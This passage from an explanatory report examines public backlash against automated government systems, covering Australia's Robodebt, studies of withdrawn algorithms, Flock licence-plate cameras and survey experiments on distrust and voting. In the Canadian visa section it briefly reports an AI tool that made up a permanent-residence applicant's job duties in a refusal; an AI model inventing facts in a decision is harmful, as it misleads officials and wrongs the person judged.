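The person was entitled to the full A$6,500 they received and owed nothing, but now has to repay 90% of it.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but most recipients of unemployment benefit don't. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy at the Australian National University, examined the scheme's data for the later inquiry and concluded in an article for Austaxpolicy that the method was completely flawed. Students fared especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had spotted the error in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

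Officers had sometimes made the same mistake of averaging incomes before 2015, but they had also checked doubtful cases with employers, which took time. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the proof themselves, sometimes payslips several years old, and the government averaged their income if they couldn't. This raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and the government could not have repeated the error so many times without automation.

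### Three years of being told

According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about 18 months after the first pilots and only months after the government automated it. It continued for another three years. Welfare recipients collected their stories online under the name Not My Debt, and community legal centres took cases to a tribunal. The tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The rulings were not published and the government did not appeal, so no higher court had to decide whether the method was lawful. *The Automated Welfare State* estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

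Court cases ended the scheme. Legal aid lawyers sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, a recipient whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a false debt. In November 2019, days before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it cancelled the debts, began refunding the money and settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 a later government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

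Scott Morrison, who had put Robodebt forward as social services minister, led the governing Liberal–National Coalition to victory in May 2019, two and a half years after criticism of the scheme began. Labor won the next election, in May 2022, after promising a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. Climate policy, living costs and Morrison's unpopularity all contributed to that result, so we can't tell how many votes Robodebt changed.

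The commission heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In July 2023 the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complicated and preferred to raise welfare payments.

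Two of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are directly about automated decision-making, which suggests the commission thought the fault lay mostly elsewhere. Seventeen concern legal advice and the government's own lawyers, and most of the rest concern the ombudsman, the tribunals, debt collection and the treatment of welfare recipients. Holmes, the commissioner, also blamed politicians for public hostility to people on benefits, according to an internal summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

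An inquiry run by a judge will naturally find legal failures, which aren't necessarily what claimants objected to. The people affected mostly complained that they didn't owe the money, couldn't get through to anyone and had to prove their innocence. These complaints fit the view that people object to bad decisions. Automation may have added to the anger mainly through the name "Robodebt", a short, contemptuous word that made unlawful income averaging, a dull accounting error, easy to remember.

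In the long run, the software did little to protect anyone from scrutiny. The royal commission referred six people for investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) heard from more than 40 witnesses about their conduct. It published its report in March 2026, almost 11 years after the scheme began.

### Speed, votes and a scandal without an algorithm

| | England's exam grades | Dutch childcare benefits | Australia's Robodebt |
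|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | 13 August 2020 | By 2014 | July 2015 |
| Wide public anger | The same day | 2018 to 2020 | End of 2016 |
| Government gives way | 17 August 2020 | January 2021 | November 2019 |
| Who mobilised | Students | Lawyers, journalists, two MPs | Recipients, legal centres |
| Next national election | Lost, July 2024 | Kept power, March 2021 | Kept power, May 2019 |

The English students had advantages unrelated to the software. They got their results at the same time, could compare the formula's grade with their teachers', and needed an answer within days because universities were filling places. Benefit claimants had no alternative figure from someone they trusted. The Hertie School argues that people successfully contested the English and Australian systems only once a larger audience could see the faulty results. This fits the order of events in all three countries,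 but it also means we never hear about systems whose errors stay hidden.

This supports the view that algorithms reduce anger, but in a different way from the experiments. People who don't know that a score picked them out, or that thousands of others have received the same false bill, have nobody to be angry with except perhaps themselves. In the Netherlands and Australia, automation and secrecy probably delayed the anger by years. Once people learned what had happened, they were as furious with the officials as one would expect.

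Both governments that faced voters soon afterwards stayed in office. The victims were too few to decide an election by themselves. Even 400,000 people are only about 2.5% of Australia's voters, and many of them would have voted against the government anyway.

The Windrush scandal in Britain followed much the same course, although officials made the decisions without an algorithm. In the years before 2018, the Home Office demanded that people who had arrived from the Caribbean decades earlier, many of them as children, prove their right to live in Britain. People who couldn't produce enough old documents lost jobs, benefits and medical care, and the government detained or deported some of them. The public noticed only after a few journalists had reported on the cases for years. The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, resigned in April 2018 during the controversy that followed, and the Conservatives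 won the next general election with a majority of 80.

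## How often unpopular systems are withdrawn, and why

England's exam formula, the Dutch risk score and Robodebt became famous because they ended in public defeat for the governments that ran them. Studying only such cases would make backlash look almost inevitable. Several researchers have instead collected larger sets of withdrawn systems, including many that never made national news.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

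In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword. They found 61 systems, of which 33 were in North America and 32 were in policing and justice.

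Redden and colleagues classed 18 of the 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. Many of these covered police facial recognition, though the researchers warn that some of those police forces may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers. The other 43 cases were systems that somebody had at least started to develop. Public bodies stopped three during development and nine after a pilot, but 31 only after putting them into use. Of those 31, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, so agencies often needed outside pressure to withdraw a system.

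The researchers also recorded why each system ended, and could give several reasons for the same one:

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, bias or fairness | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
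| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

The reasons add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system. Press coverage often quoted campaigners, so the protest and media rows overlap, and between 26 and 50 systems faced at least one of the two. Civil society criticism includes research reports as well as protests, so not all 26 cases amount to a backlash. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city councils passing bans, usually after years of campaigning, and many of the others were lawsuits by people the systems had harmed.

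Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason in the table, which fits the view that people object to bad decisions, whoever makes them. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to review PRECOBS, a program for predicting crime, and drew on their findings when it decided to drop it. But effectiveness is also the easiest reason for officials to give, because an agency under attack finds it less embarrassing to announce that a tool did not work than to admit that protesters were right. The table doesn't show how often agencies cited effectiveness for this reason.

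The search method probably exaggerated the role of protest, because campaigners and journalists mostly know about systems they have criticised. Many projects end with little publicity. Tech Monitor reports that the British government's AI incubator had tested 57 projects by December 2024, and 11 had moved on to further testing or wider use. The government also closed pilots to spend more on replacing old computer systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*.

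### Why a list gives no rate

To compare how often different kinds of algorithms are withdrawn, we need to know how many were in use. Suppose a country's public bodies withdrew 40 algorithms after protests, 30 in policing and 10 in welfare. If the police had used 3,000 algorithms and welfare agencies only 200, then 30 ÷ 3,000 = 1% of the police systems and 10 ÷ 200 = 5% of the welfare systems were withdrawn. The welfare systems were five times as likely to be withdrawn after protests, although three times as many police systems were.

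Even the 5% withdrawal rate doesn't show that using an algorithm made withdrawal more likely. Suppose that welfare agencies also ran 1,000 schemes in which staff made every decision, and withdrew 80 of them after protests. That rate would be 8%, so schemes that used an algorithm would have been less likely to end this way. The list of 40 can't be used to make this comparison because it leaves out the schemes run by staff.

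Governments rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate how often algorithmic systems are withdrawn. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that few countries have open registers of the algorithms they use, and that governments' internal lists are limited too. None of the counts includes human-run schemes, so nobody can calculate whether algorithmic systems are withdrawn more often.

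A list of cancellations also leaves out systems that were delayed or never adopted because of public distrust. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* names low public trust among the things slowing adoption in US agencies, along with staff shortages and trouble with procurement and funding. If officials avoid the projects most likely to anger people, a count of withdrawals understates the public's influence.

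### Ninety-one withdrawals among 2,109 incidents

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) provides a newer count with a known total. It uses the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of harms and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the field describing each organisation's response for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They removed 52, mostly because the case did not involve an AI system or because the owner had only changed the system or later brought it back. The remaining 91 are 4.3% of the database. Owners had launched 77 of these systems before abandoning them.

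Outside pressure, including public anger on social media and criticism from advocacy groups, contributed to about half of the 91 withdrawals, so it helped end a system in only about 2% of recorded controversies. The true figure could be higher, because contributors may not update an entry when a system closes later, and some entries concern scams or datasets, where there may be no system to withdraw. The share of all algorithms withdrawn this way must be much smaller, unless most algorithms cause a controversy.

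Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. They described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their employers should have abandoned. Technical problems, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of these 17 projects, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one. In the incident database, by contrast, ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of 91 cases. The survey was very small and its respondents volunteered, but it suggests that most of what we know about failed algorithms comes from the unusual ones that reached the news.

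### What makes a campaign succeed

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, of which 24 ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They drew partly on the same incident database, yet their share is 60%, mainly because they looked for systems that critics wanted to abolish. They also chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, and stopped adding cases when new ones brought no new themes. They counted a system as abandoned if even one user had dropped it. The 60% therefore describes their sample, and they do not present it as a success rate.

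Their sample is more useful for showing how campaigns unfold. Johnson and colleagues identify six phases, which can repeat or come in a different order:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics test its results or investigate how its owners designed it.
- **Dissemination:** they take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
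- **Dialogue:** the owners answer, deny the harm or try to discredit the critics.
- **Decision:** the owners keep, repair or abandon the system, or a court or legislature forces them to stop.
- **Death:** the owners wind the system down, and the people it harmed may seek redress.

It can take a long time for the public to learn that a system exists. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Working out what is wrong with a system can also be laborious, because outsiders seldom have access to it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers estimated how a proposed formula for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients by working with home care nurses who filled in the patients' assessments.

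Only a few of the campaigns held demonstrations, and each of those opposed a system in one place, as the English students did. Tenants in Brooklyn, for example, protested outside their building against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition.

Johnson and colleagues compared quick endings with slow ones and found seven factors that seemed to matter. Owners abandoned systems sooner when:

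- the people harmed used the product themselves, as with a chatbot, instead of being subject to an agency's decisions;
- critics could identify and attack the purpose for which the owners had adopted it;
- few other processes depended on it;
- the owners had announced it early;
- outsiders could test it;
- the criticism was highly visible;
- lawmakers were willing to act.

Publicity could end a system quickly. Oregon had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press reported on it, and the state decided to halt it two weeks later. When critics had to go to court, the process took years. Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state could explain one recipient's reduction. Ending its use took three years and a court ruling. In a similar case in Idaho, the claimants' legal team worked 2,000 hours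 and spent more than $40,000 on expert fees. When such a system ends, officials who have stopped assessing people by hand must quickly find another way to do it.

The seven factors come from a close reading of the cases, without a statistical test, and several tend to occur together. For example, a chatbot is easy to test, has users who notice its mistakes and can be switched off without disrupting anything else, so when one is withdrawn it is hard to tell which of these was the reason.

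Withdrawal is often only partial. Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing program PredPol in 2020, but public records showed that the company, later renamed Geolitica, still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In most cases, owners also left the algorithm's past decisions in place. A campaign can therefore be counted as a success even though the product is still used elsewhere and most of the people it harmed get nothing.

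### Jordan's cash transfers and Canada's visas

Two systems that survived criticism are Jordan's Takaful, which allocates cash assistance to poor families, and the software that sorts applications to visit Canada.

Johnson and colleagues report that Jordanian officials refused to reveal which social and economic indicators Takaful used to measure poverty. Families could not check whether their assessments were correct, and outside researchers could not test the system properly. It was still running when the study came out in 2024. Several factors that slow a campaign were present: families had not chosen to use the system, and the government would need another way to choose between poor families if it stopped. Takaful also gives out money, and Raviv's experiments suggest that people accept algorithms more readily for help than for punishment. Rejected families may have been less accepting,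 but they were scattered, and those who received money had a reason to want the payments to continue.

Canada uses software to process temporary visa applications from people abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) that the software sorts applications by complexity and can find some applicants eligible by itself. Only an officer can refuse an application, and officers do not see the rules the software applied. In its own assessment, the government rates the system's overall impact as "moderate". The immigration department kept a simple decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, because more complex models would have been harder to explain.

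That explanation did little to help applicants. Das and colleagues analysed discussions on Reddit and found that people compared bank balances and waiting times to guess why officers had refused them, and rarely mentioned the algorithm. Immigration lawyers criticised software in the visa system, but their best-known complaint concerned Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that summarises applications for officers. The lawyers said Chinook led to generic refusals that ignored applicants' evidence.

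The triage system is unlikely to provoke a backlash because it leaves all the decisions that anger applicants to people. The applicants also live abroad and can't vote in Canada. The government has expanded its use of AI, and the immigration department (IRCC) has set rules for this use in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In Policy Options, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart describe a permanent residence refusal in which an AI tool made up the applicant's job duties. The department acknowledged using the tool, but the government still plans to deploy AI "at scale" to cut costs.

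### Who stopped Sidewalk Labs?

Some projects end for reasons that are hard to classify. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, won a competition to plan a 12-acre district on Toronto's waterfront. It proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and sensors that would record how people used the area, so that software could help to run it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner who advised the company, resigned in 2018 over how other organisations might handle the data. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court in 2019, and residents formed Block Sidewalk.

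Opponents also had objections unrelated to data. The company wanted to develop much more than the original 12 acres, and many people in Toronto disliked the idea of a private firm planning public land. In October 2019 the public agency in charge held it to the 12 acres. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, weeks before the agency was due to make its final decision. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed economic uncertainty caused by the pandemic.

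Doctoroff's explanation is plausible, since nobody knew that spring what city property would be worth. But campaigners had helped to delay the project until the pandemic arrived, and the smaller site had made it less profitable. If the company had started building in 2019, it might well have continued. A researcher could reasonably classify the case as civil society protest, legal action, political intervention or a supplier's decision. The case is also weak evidence about resentment of algorithms, because the software had not yet been used to make any decisions.

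### Licence-plate cameras in American cities

The numbers of users and withdrawals are both roughly known for one American product, Flock Safety's licence plate cameras. The cameras photograph passing cars, read their plates and alert the police to cars on lists, such as lists of stolen vehicles. As with facial recognition, an officer makes the stop, but the software largely determines who gets stopped.

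Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reports that more than 200 local governments have ended contracts with Flock since 2021, more than 90 of them in August 2026. Flock says that over 5,000 communities use its products (TechSpot, 2026), which gives a withdrawal rate of about 4%. Roughly 165 of the withdrawals took place in the first eight months of 2026, so the rate at the end of 2025 would have been about 1%. EFF, a digital rights group, counted at least 23 places that ended or rejected Flock programmes in 2025 and was already celebrating a shift.

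The 4% is approximate. The withdrawals come from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, which the privacy group Secure Justice maintains with help from the public, and they include suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew. Some of those cities may return to Flock. Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew, but were still negotiating with the company in September. Flock also says that new city contracts have outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, which would mean the system is still spreading despite the backlash.

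Errors are one source of the anger. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles found that police investigated 161 car owners in two months after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. But many complaints concern what people do with the data. A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock information. Mountain View, California, ended its contract after a case of unauthorised access (Lee, 2026, *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*), while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras. Michigan Public (2026) reports fears that local records could help federal agents find people to deport.

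These complaints fit the view that people object more to harmful uses than to a machine's judgement. The technology still matters, because critics see danger in the scale of the records, and no police force could employ enough people to write down every passing licence plate.

The opposition has also crossed party lines. Fortune (2026) reports that left-leaning Tempe and right-leaning Cave Creek, both in Arizona, dropped Flock within three hours of each other. The Republican governors of Texas and Florida criticised or restricted the cameras in the same month. *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (DeFlock The USA, 2026) reports that the city's council voted unanimously in November to switch its cameras off. These cameras record everyone who drives past, including voters and council members, whereas a welfare fraud score affects a minority whom many voters never meet.

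## Whether distrust turns into political action

Flock's opponents took their objections to city councils, but most people who dislike an algorithm do much less. Someone rejected by an algorithm can accept the decision, appeal, avoid the system in future, sue, protest or vote against the government that bought it. Researchers have asked people about many of these responses, but they know far less about what people actually do and almost nothing about how they vote.

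### Working for an algorithm

Distrust might become political through personal experience. If software rejects a worker for a better job, the worker could conclude that governments shouldn't let software decide who gets parole. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this idea with people doing paid work.

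In February 2023 the researchers invited 2,375 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk to take part, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The workers first earned $0.80 for answering questions on social issues, including whether they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should get food stamps.

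The workers then heard about two more jobs. One paid $1 for cataloguing short texts. The other paid $3 for rating the tone of comments, and its advert described it as suitable for people good at seeing the bigger picture. The researchers wanted the higher pay and the compliment to make everyone prefer the second job.

Three days later, workers who followed a link learned which job they had been given. Some read that a computer algorithm had chosen them for it by evaluating their earlier answers, and others that a named member of the human resources team had. The researchers had actually assigned both the job and the stated decision-maker at random, and everyone did the same work under one label or the other.

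About a third of the workers sent feedback on the decision, mostly people who had missed out on the better job. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally". Another, whom a human had supposedly assessed, wrote that "Danielle has no idea who I am". The two complaints were almost the same, which fits the view that people object to bad decisions.

The other half of the experiment was in the work itself. Each worker rated eight short comments by experts. For some workers, seven of the comments were hopeful about AI, saying, for example, that it might judge more consistently than tired or emotional humans. For others, seven were worried, for instance about hidden racial discrimination. In both groups, the eighth comment took the opposite side. A comparison group read about fashion trends instead. Four to seven days later, the workers were invited to a seemingly unrelated survey by what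 looked like a different employer. The survey repeated the questions about public policy.

Working for the algorithm rather than a human made people less satisfied with their assignment and reduced the effort they put into it. They also seemed to classify the comments less accurately, though that difference was only marginally significant. But their views on AI in public policy did not change. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale and could easily be due to chance. Even immediately after the task, workers whom the algorithm had refused the better job were no more hostile to AI in government than the rest.

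Reading and rating the hopeful comments moved people about 0.04 points towards supporting AI on the same scale. That average is small, but the shifts were larger on some questions. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among people who had read about AI's benefits than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read about its risks. The hopeful comments raised support among sceptics, and the worrying ones lowered it among people who had started out favourable. Neither set had much effect on views about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

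These results suggest that a newspaper story can do more than a rejection letter to turn opinion against a system. They fit the Dutch benefits scandal, in which families faced ruinous repayment demands for years before press reports made them a political issue. But the hopeful comments had a stronger effect than the worrying ones, so a government that explained a system's benefits early might win support for it, at least if its decisions don't punish people.

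Of the workers who read the worrying comments, about a quarter found the warning about racial discrimination most convincing. Nearly as many chose the objection that AI uses data about groups to make decisions about individuals, which the English students also raised about their grades.

### Why a bad experience may stay personal

Margalit and Raviv offer several explanations for why a bad experience with an algorithm did not change people's politics. One is that people may not connect the two. Political scientists have found that personal experiences often stay separate from politics until journalists or politicians link them. For example, losing a job can feel like bad luck until a candidate blames a trade deal. When the experiment took place, neither American party had taken up AI in government as a cause, and the Republican and Democratic workers held similar views on it.

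Alternatively, people may see the connection but give it little weight. A worker who missed out on $2 could reasonably think that one bad decision is weak evidence of whether AI would distribute food stamps fairly. If so, people are judging the policy by its effects on society, as many would want voters to do.

Experience may also affect opinions only about similar decisions. The researchers asked about patrols, parole, visas and homeless shelters. Workers turned down by software might have objected more strongly to using software to hire civil servants, so questions about hiring might have shown a larger change in opinion.

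The stake was also only $2, far less than a year's childcare benefit, and researchers can't ethically impose a loss that large. The result therefore applies to everyday encounters with algorithms, such as a refused refund, and much less to the few that ruin people. People harmed that badly may be the ones who start campaigns. Australia's Not My Debt began with people who had received false bills, and a few determined people can be enough to cause a backlash if journalists pay attention to them.

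The date also matters because only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which had come out about three months earlier. People with firmer opinions about AI might be harder to persuade with eight comments. If politicians begin to campaign on the subject, people might also start to treat their own bad experiences as evidence. Margalit and Raviv expect that people may update their views this readily for only a short period.

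### Disapproval that spares the party

People who turn against a use of AI may not punish the politicians responsible. The team that ran the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail looked for such punishment in American election campaigns. Campaigns are only a partial parallel, because AI in a campaign doesn't decide anybody's grade or benefit, but they let researchers link an unpopular use of AI to a particular party.

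*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies from 2024 covering more than 7,600 Americans. In April, a representative sample of 1,199 people rated 15 ways campaigns use AI. About 68% thought that attacking an opponent with deepfakes (fake but realistic recordings) violated campaign norms, and 48% thought the same of even a routine use such as deciding where to spend campaign resources.

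In June, 1,985 people either read nothing or read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, target them or run their own operations. Of those who read about deception, 38% supported a complete stop to AI development, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. They were also more likely to feel that they were losing control over their own lives. But their opinion of the parties and their belief that elections were fair did not change significantly.

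The last study, later that month, was a more direct test. Its 4,451 participants were Democrats, Republicans and independents, and some read that candidates from one party had used AI deceptively. Democrats and Republicans accepted that their own party had broken the rules but didn't rate it lower, and independents didn't rate the offending party lower either. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, and found no substantial change in party ratings in any group. Among Democrats, support for halting AI rose whichever party was responsible.

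This pattern would count against the expectation that voters will punish governments that misuse algorithms. A party could gain from using AI deceptively and lose no goodwill, while making the public more hostile to everyone else who uses the technology. Wanting tighter rules is still a political response, though, and it may reach politicians other than through elections. Jungherr and colleagues caution that such pressure can have no effect, as Americans' persistent concern about guns has shown.

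The studies have limits. Participants gave their opinion of the party soon after reading a short text, whereas in a real scandal they would hear about it for months, partly from the party's opponents. Liking a party is also different from voting for it. American voters are unusually loyal to their parties, so a similar scandal might lose a party more support in a country where people switch easily. And a candidate who shares a fake video of a rival harms the rival, but a minister whose software wrongly demands thousands of pounds from the party's own supporters harms the people who would otherwise make excuses for the party.

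The texts did resemble what voters were reading. Of the 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections that the researchers analyzed, almost 64% dealt with deception and under 9% with using AI for outreach or campaign operations. If reading shapes opinion more than experience does, as it did for the workers Margalit and Raviv studied, the public will tend to judge AI by its worst uses.

### Staying away

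People can also respond to an algorithm by refusing to take part, which is easier to overlook than protest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, studied organised online discussions in which citizens debate a public question. Supporters hope AI can make such discussions work for large groups by summarising arguments or checking facts. AI could also make decisions about the participants, such as who gets a place and whose behaviour is disruptive.

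In a February 2025 survey, 1,850 Germans, sampled with quotas to match the population, rated how interested they would be in joining discussions. Each person read descriptions of six of 12 possible tasks. Three, chosen at random, described AI doing the task, and the other three described human moderators doing it. Interest was above the middle of the scale in 47.4% of the answers about human moderators and 40.0% of those about AI. Average interest was 0.30 points lower for AI on a seven-point scale, a small effect (Cohen's d of roughly 0.15). People also expected the discussions to be worse with AI, and the share of quality ratings above the midpoint was 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for human moderators.

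A further 761 answers, from people who had expressed no interest in at least one of the sessions, explain some of the reluctance. Of these answers, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and another 13% mentioned a preference for dealing with humans.

The use of AI put people off taking part more if they saw greater risks in AI for society, and less if they saw greater benefits. Their attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", because it cuts across the familiar gaps in education and income. If a city used AI to run a public consultation on police cameras, the residents most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay at home, and officials could mistake their absence for consent.

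People's stated interest in joining is weak evidence that they would attend. Many of the 40% would probably never log in, just as most of the Dutch who opposed cruise missiles in the 1980s never joined a demonstration. The difference between the two versions is more reliable than either percentage, but we don't know whether it would grow or shrink among people who received a real invitation.

### Complaints, lawsuits and protest

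Someone who has lost a job or a benefit has a stronger reason to act than someone who skips a discussion. In an experiment published in October 2023, RAND asked a representative sample of 5,000 Americans what they would do in two hypothetical situations, and randomly varied whether an AI algorithm or human staff made the decision in each. In the first, a well-qualified applicant submitted a CV and a video interview and didn't get the job. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged an unemployed person's claim as possible fraud and denied the benefit.

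The gap in perceived fairness was enormous, and much larger than in most of the research on aversion to algorithms. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take various steps if the same thing happened to them. The researchers report these answers only for people who had judged the decision process unfair:

| | Job: staff | Job: algorithm | Benefit: staff | Benefit: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
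| Judged the process unfair | 23.4% | 65.3% | 41.5% | 70.0% |
| *Of these, likely to:* | | | | |
| Do nothing | 56.7% | 56.5% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| Complain or appeal | 46.0% | 48.5% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| Sue on their own | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Join a class action | 41.7% | 48.0% | 55.8% | 61.1% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because people rated each step separately. Among those who thought the process unfair, the algorithm made only a modest difference. In both stories, they were somewhat more likely to join a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group) if an algorithm had made the decision. In the benefit story, they were also more likely to complain and less likely to do nothing. Their willingness to file their own lawsuit did not differ significantly.

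But the lower rows cover only people who thought the process unfair, so they compare different kinds of people. Nearly three times as many participants called the hiring process unfair when it used an algorithm, so the 600 who objected to human staff were a small group and may have been more easily angered. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for all participants. In the benefit story, 61% of those who read about an algorithm (0.700 × 0.872) both thought the process unfair and would probably complain, compared with 33% of those who read about staff (0.415 × 0.798). For joining a class action over the job, the figures are 31% and 10%.

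The true gaps are probably narrower, because some people who thought the process was fair would have appealed anyway, and there were more of them in the versions with human staff. Still, using an algorithm seems to increase the number of potential complainants mainly because more people think something unfair has happened.

Their reasons had more to do with mistakes than with prejudice. In the job story, 79.8% of those who read about the algorithm agreed that the process might not identify the best candidates, compared with 59.8% of those who read about staff. Suspicion of bias was almost equal, at 55.3% and 52.5%. Among people who thought the hiring unfair, more suspected bias in the staff (73.0%) than in the algorithm (63.4%). This matches Bigman and colleagues' finding that people see less prejudice in algorithms, but the lower suspicion didn't make people less willing to join a lawsuit.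 Weaker outrage over algorithmic bias may therefore do little to protect an employer if applicants think the software makes poor choices.

The experiment also shows how one bad decision could lead people to distrust a whole technology. Among people who read about an algorithm, those who judged the process unfair were more likely than the rest to say that humans generally make more accurate, less biased and more transparent decisions. People who judged the staff unfair were no more critical of human decisions in general than people who didn't. Of participants who had read two stories about AI, 80% agreed that it needed greater oversight, compared with about 57% of those who had read none.

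Margalit and Raviv's workers, by contrast, didn't generalise from a bad decision. The results probably differ because RAND's participants read about a decision that harmed somebody else, rather than experiencing one themselves, and answered the general questions minutes later.

Even the high figures in the table are weak evidence about real complaints. A class action involves a lawyer, a deadline and a form, and in Australia most people with false welfare debts never challenged them at a tribunal. An individual appeal also isn't political backlash, although many successful appeals can help to cause it.

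Researchers have studied protest itself less. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, surveyed 304 students at a large German university about admissions by algorithm and by people. The less fair students thought the algorithm's procedure or results were, the more they intended to protest against it. But on average they considered the algorithm fairer than human selectors in both respects, so a university that switched to an algorithm might face less protest.

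The survey didn't randomly vary the students' sense of fairness, so a general readiness to protest could explain both answers. The students had also already been admitted, which makes them poor stand-ins for rejected applicants. In an experiment on sexist AI, Akay and colleagues changed how threatened people felt without changing their willingness to act. Changing people's opinions may therefore not change their intentions, even if the two are linked.

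### Lost jobs and votes

The voting evidence on automation concerns machines that replace workers. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research linking industrial robots to rising support for the far right and economic nationalism. Workers in that research blamed trade and immigration for their insecurity rather than the machines.

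AI seems to have had the opposite electoral effect so far. Antoniades and colleagues compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using millions of job advertisements to measure demand for AI skills relative to the number of unemployed people. To estimate the effect, they used the surge in demand after ChatGPT's release, which was larger in some counties than others because of the jobs already there. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 0.1% in the share of vacancies involving AI, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points.

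The researchers give two reasons. Moderate voters in places with more work rewarded the party in the White House, and the new jobs attracted highly educated people, who tend to vote Democratic. Because a Democrat was president, the result can't show whether AI jobs help the left or whichever party is in office. The effect is also surprisingly large for so few vacancies, although it held when they accounted for robots, imports, Covid-19 and local economic changes.

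None of this shows how people vote after an algorithm has made a decision about them. Robots replace workers without making decisions about them, and a factory's closure affects a whole town, while fraud scores affect scattered families. The research on robots is still relevant to algorithms, because a technology can change votes even if the people it harms don't blame it. A family that loses its benefits because of a score it has never heard of may vote against a government it considers heartless. The algorithm would then have done political damage without provoking any backlash against algorithms.

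### What a test on votes would need

Election results after the scandals in England, the Netherlands and Australia don't show whether distrust turned into political action either, because so much else was happening that could have affected the vote. A direct test would compare the votes of people who received a decision from an algorithm with those of people who received the same decision from an official.

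An agency introducing software one office at a time could choose the order by lottery. Some welfare offices would switch before an election, and the rest would apply the same rules by hand until after it. Error rates and waiting times would have to be similar in both groups, or the comparison would reflect differences in service rather than reactions to the algorithm. Each letter would also have to say whether a person or software made the decision, since people can't resent an algorithm if they don't know it was used.

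Ordinary election results would be too crude to show the effect. If 2% of a district's voters received a refusal, and getting it from an algorithm turned an extra 5% of them against the government, the district's result would change by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the usual swings.

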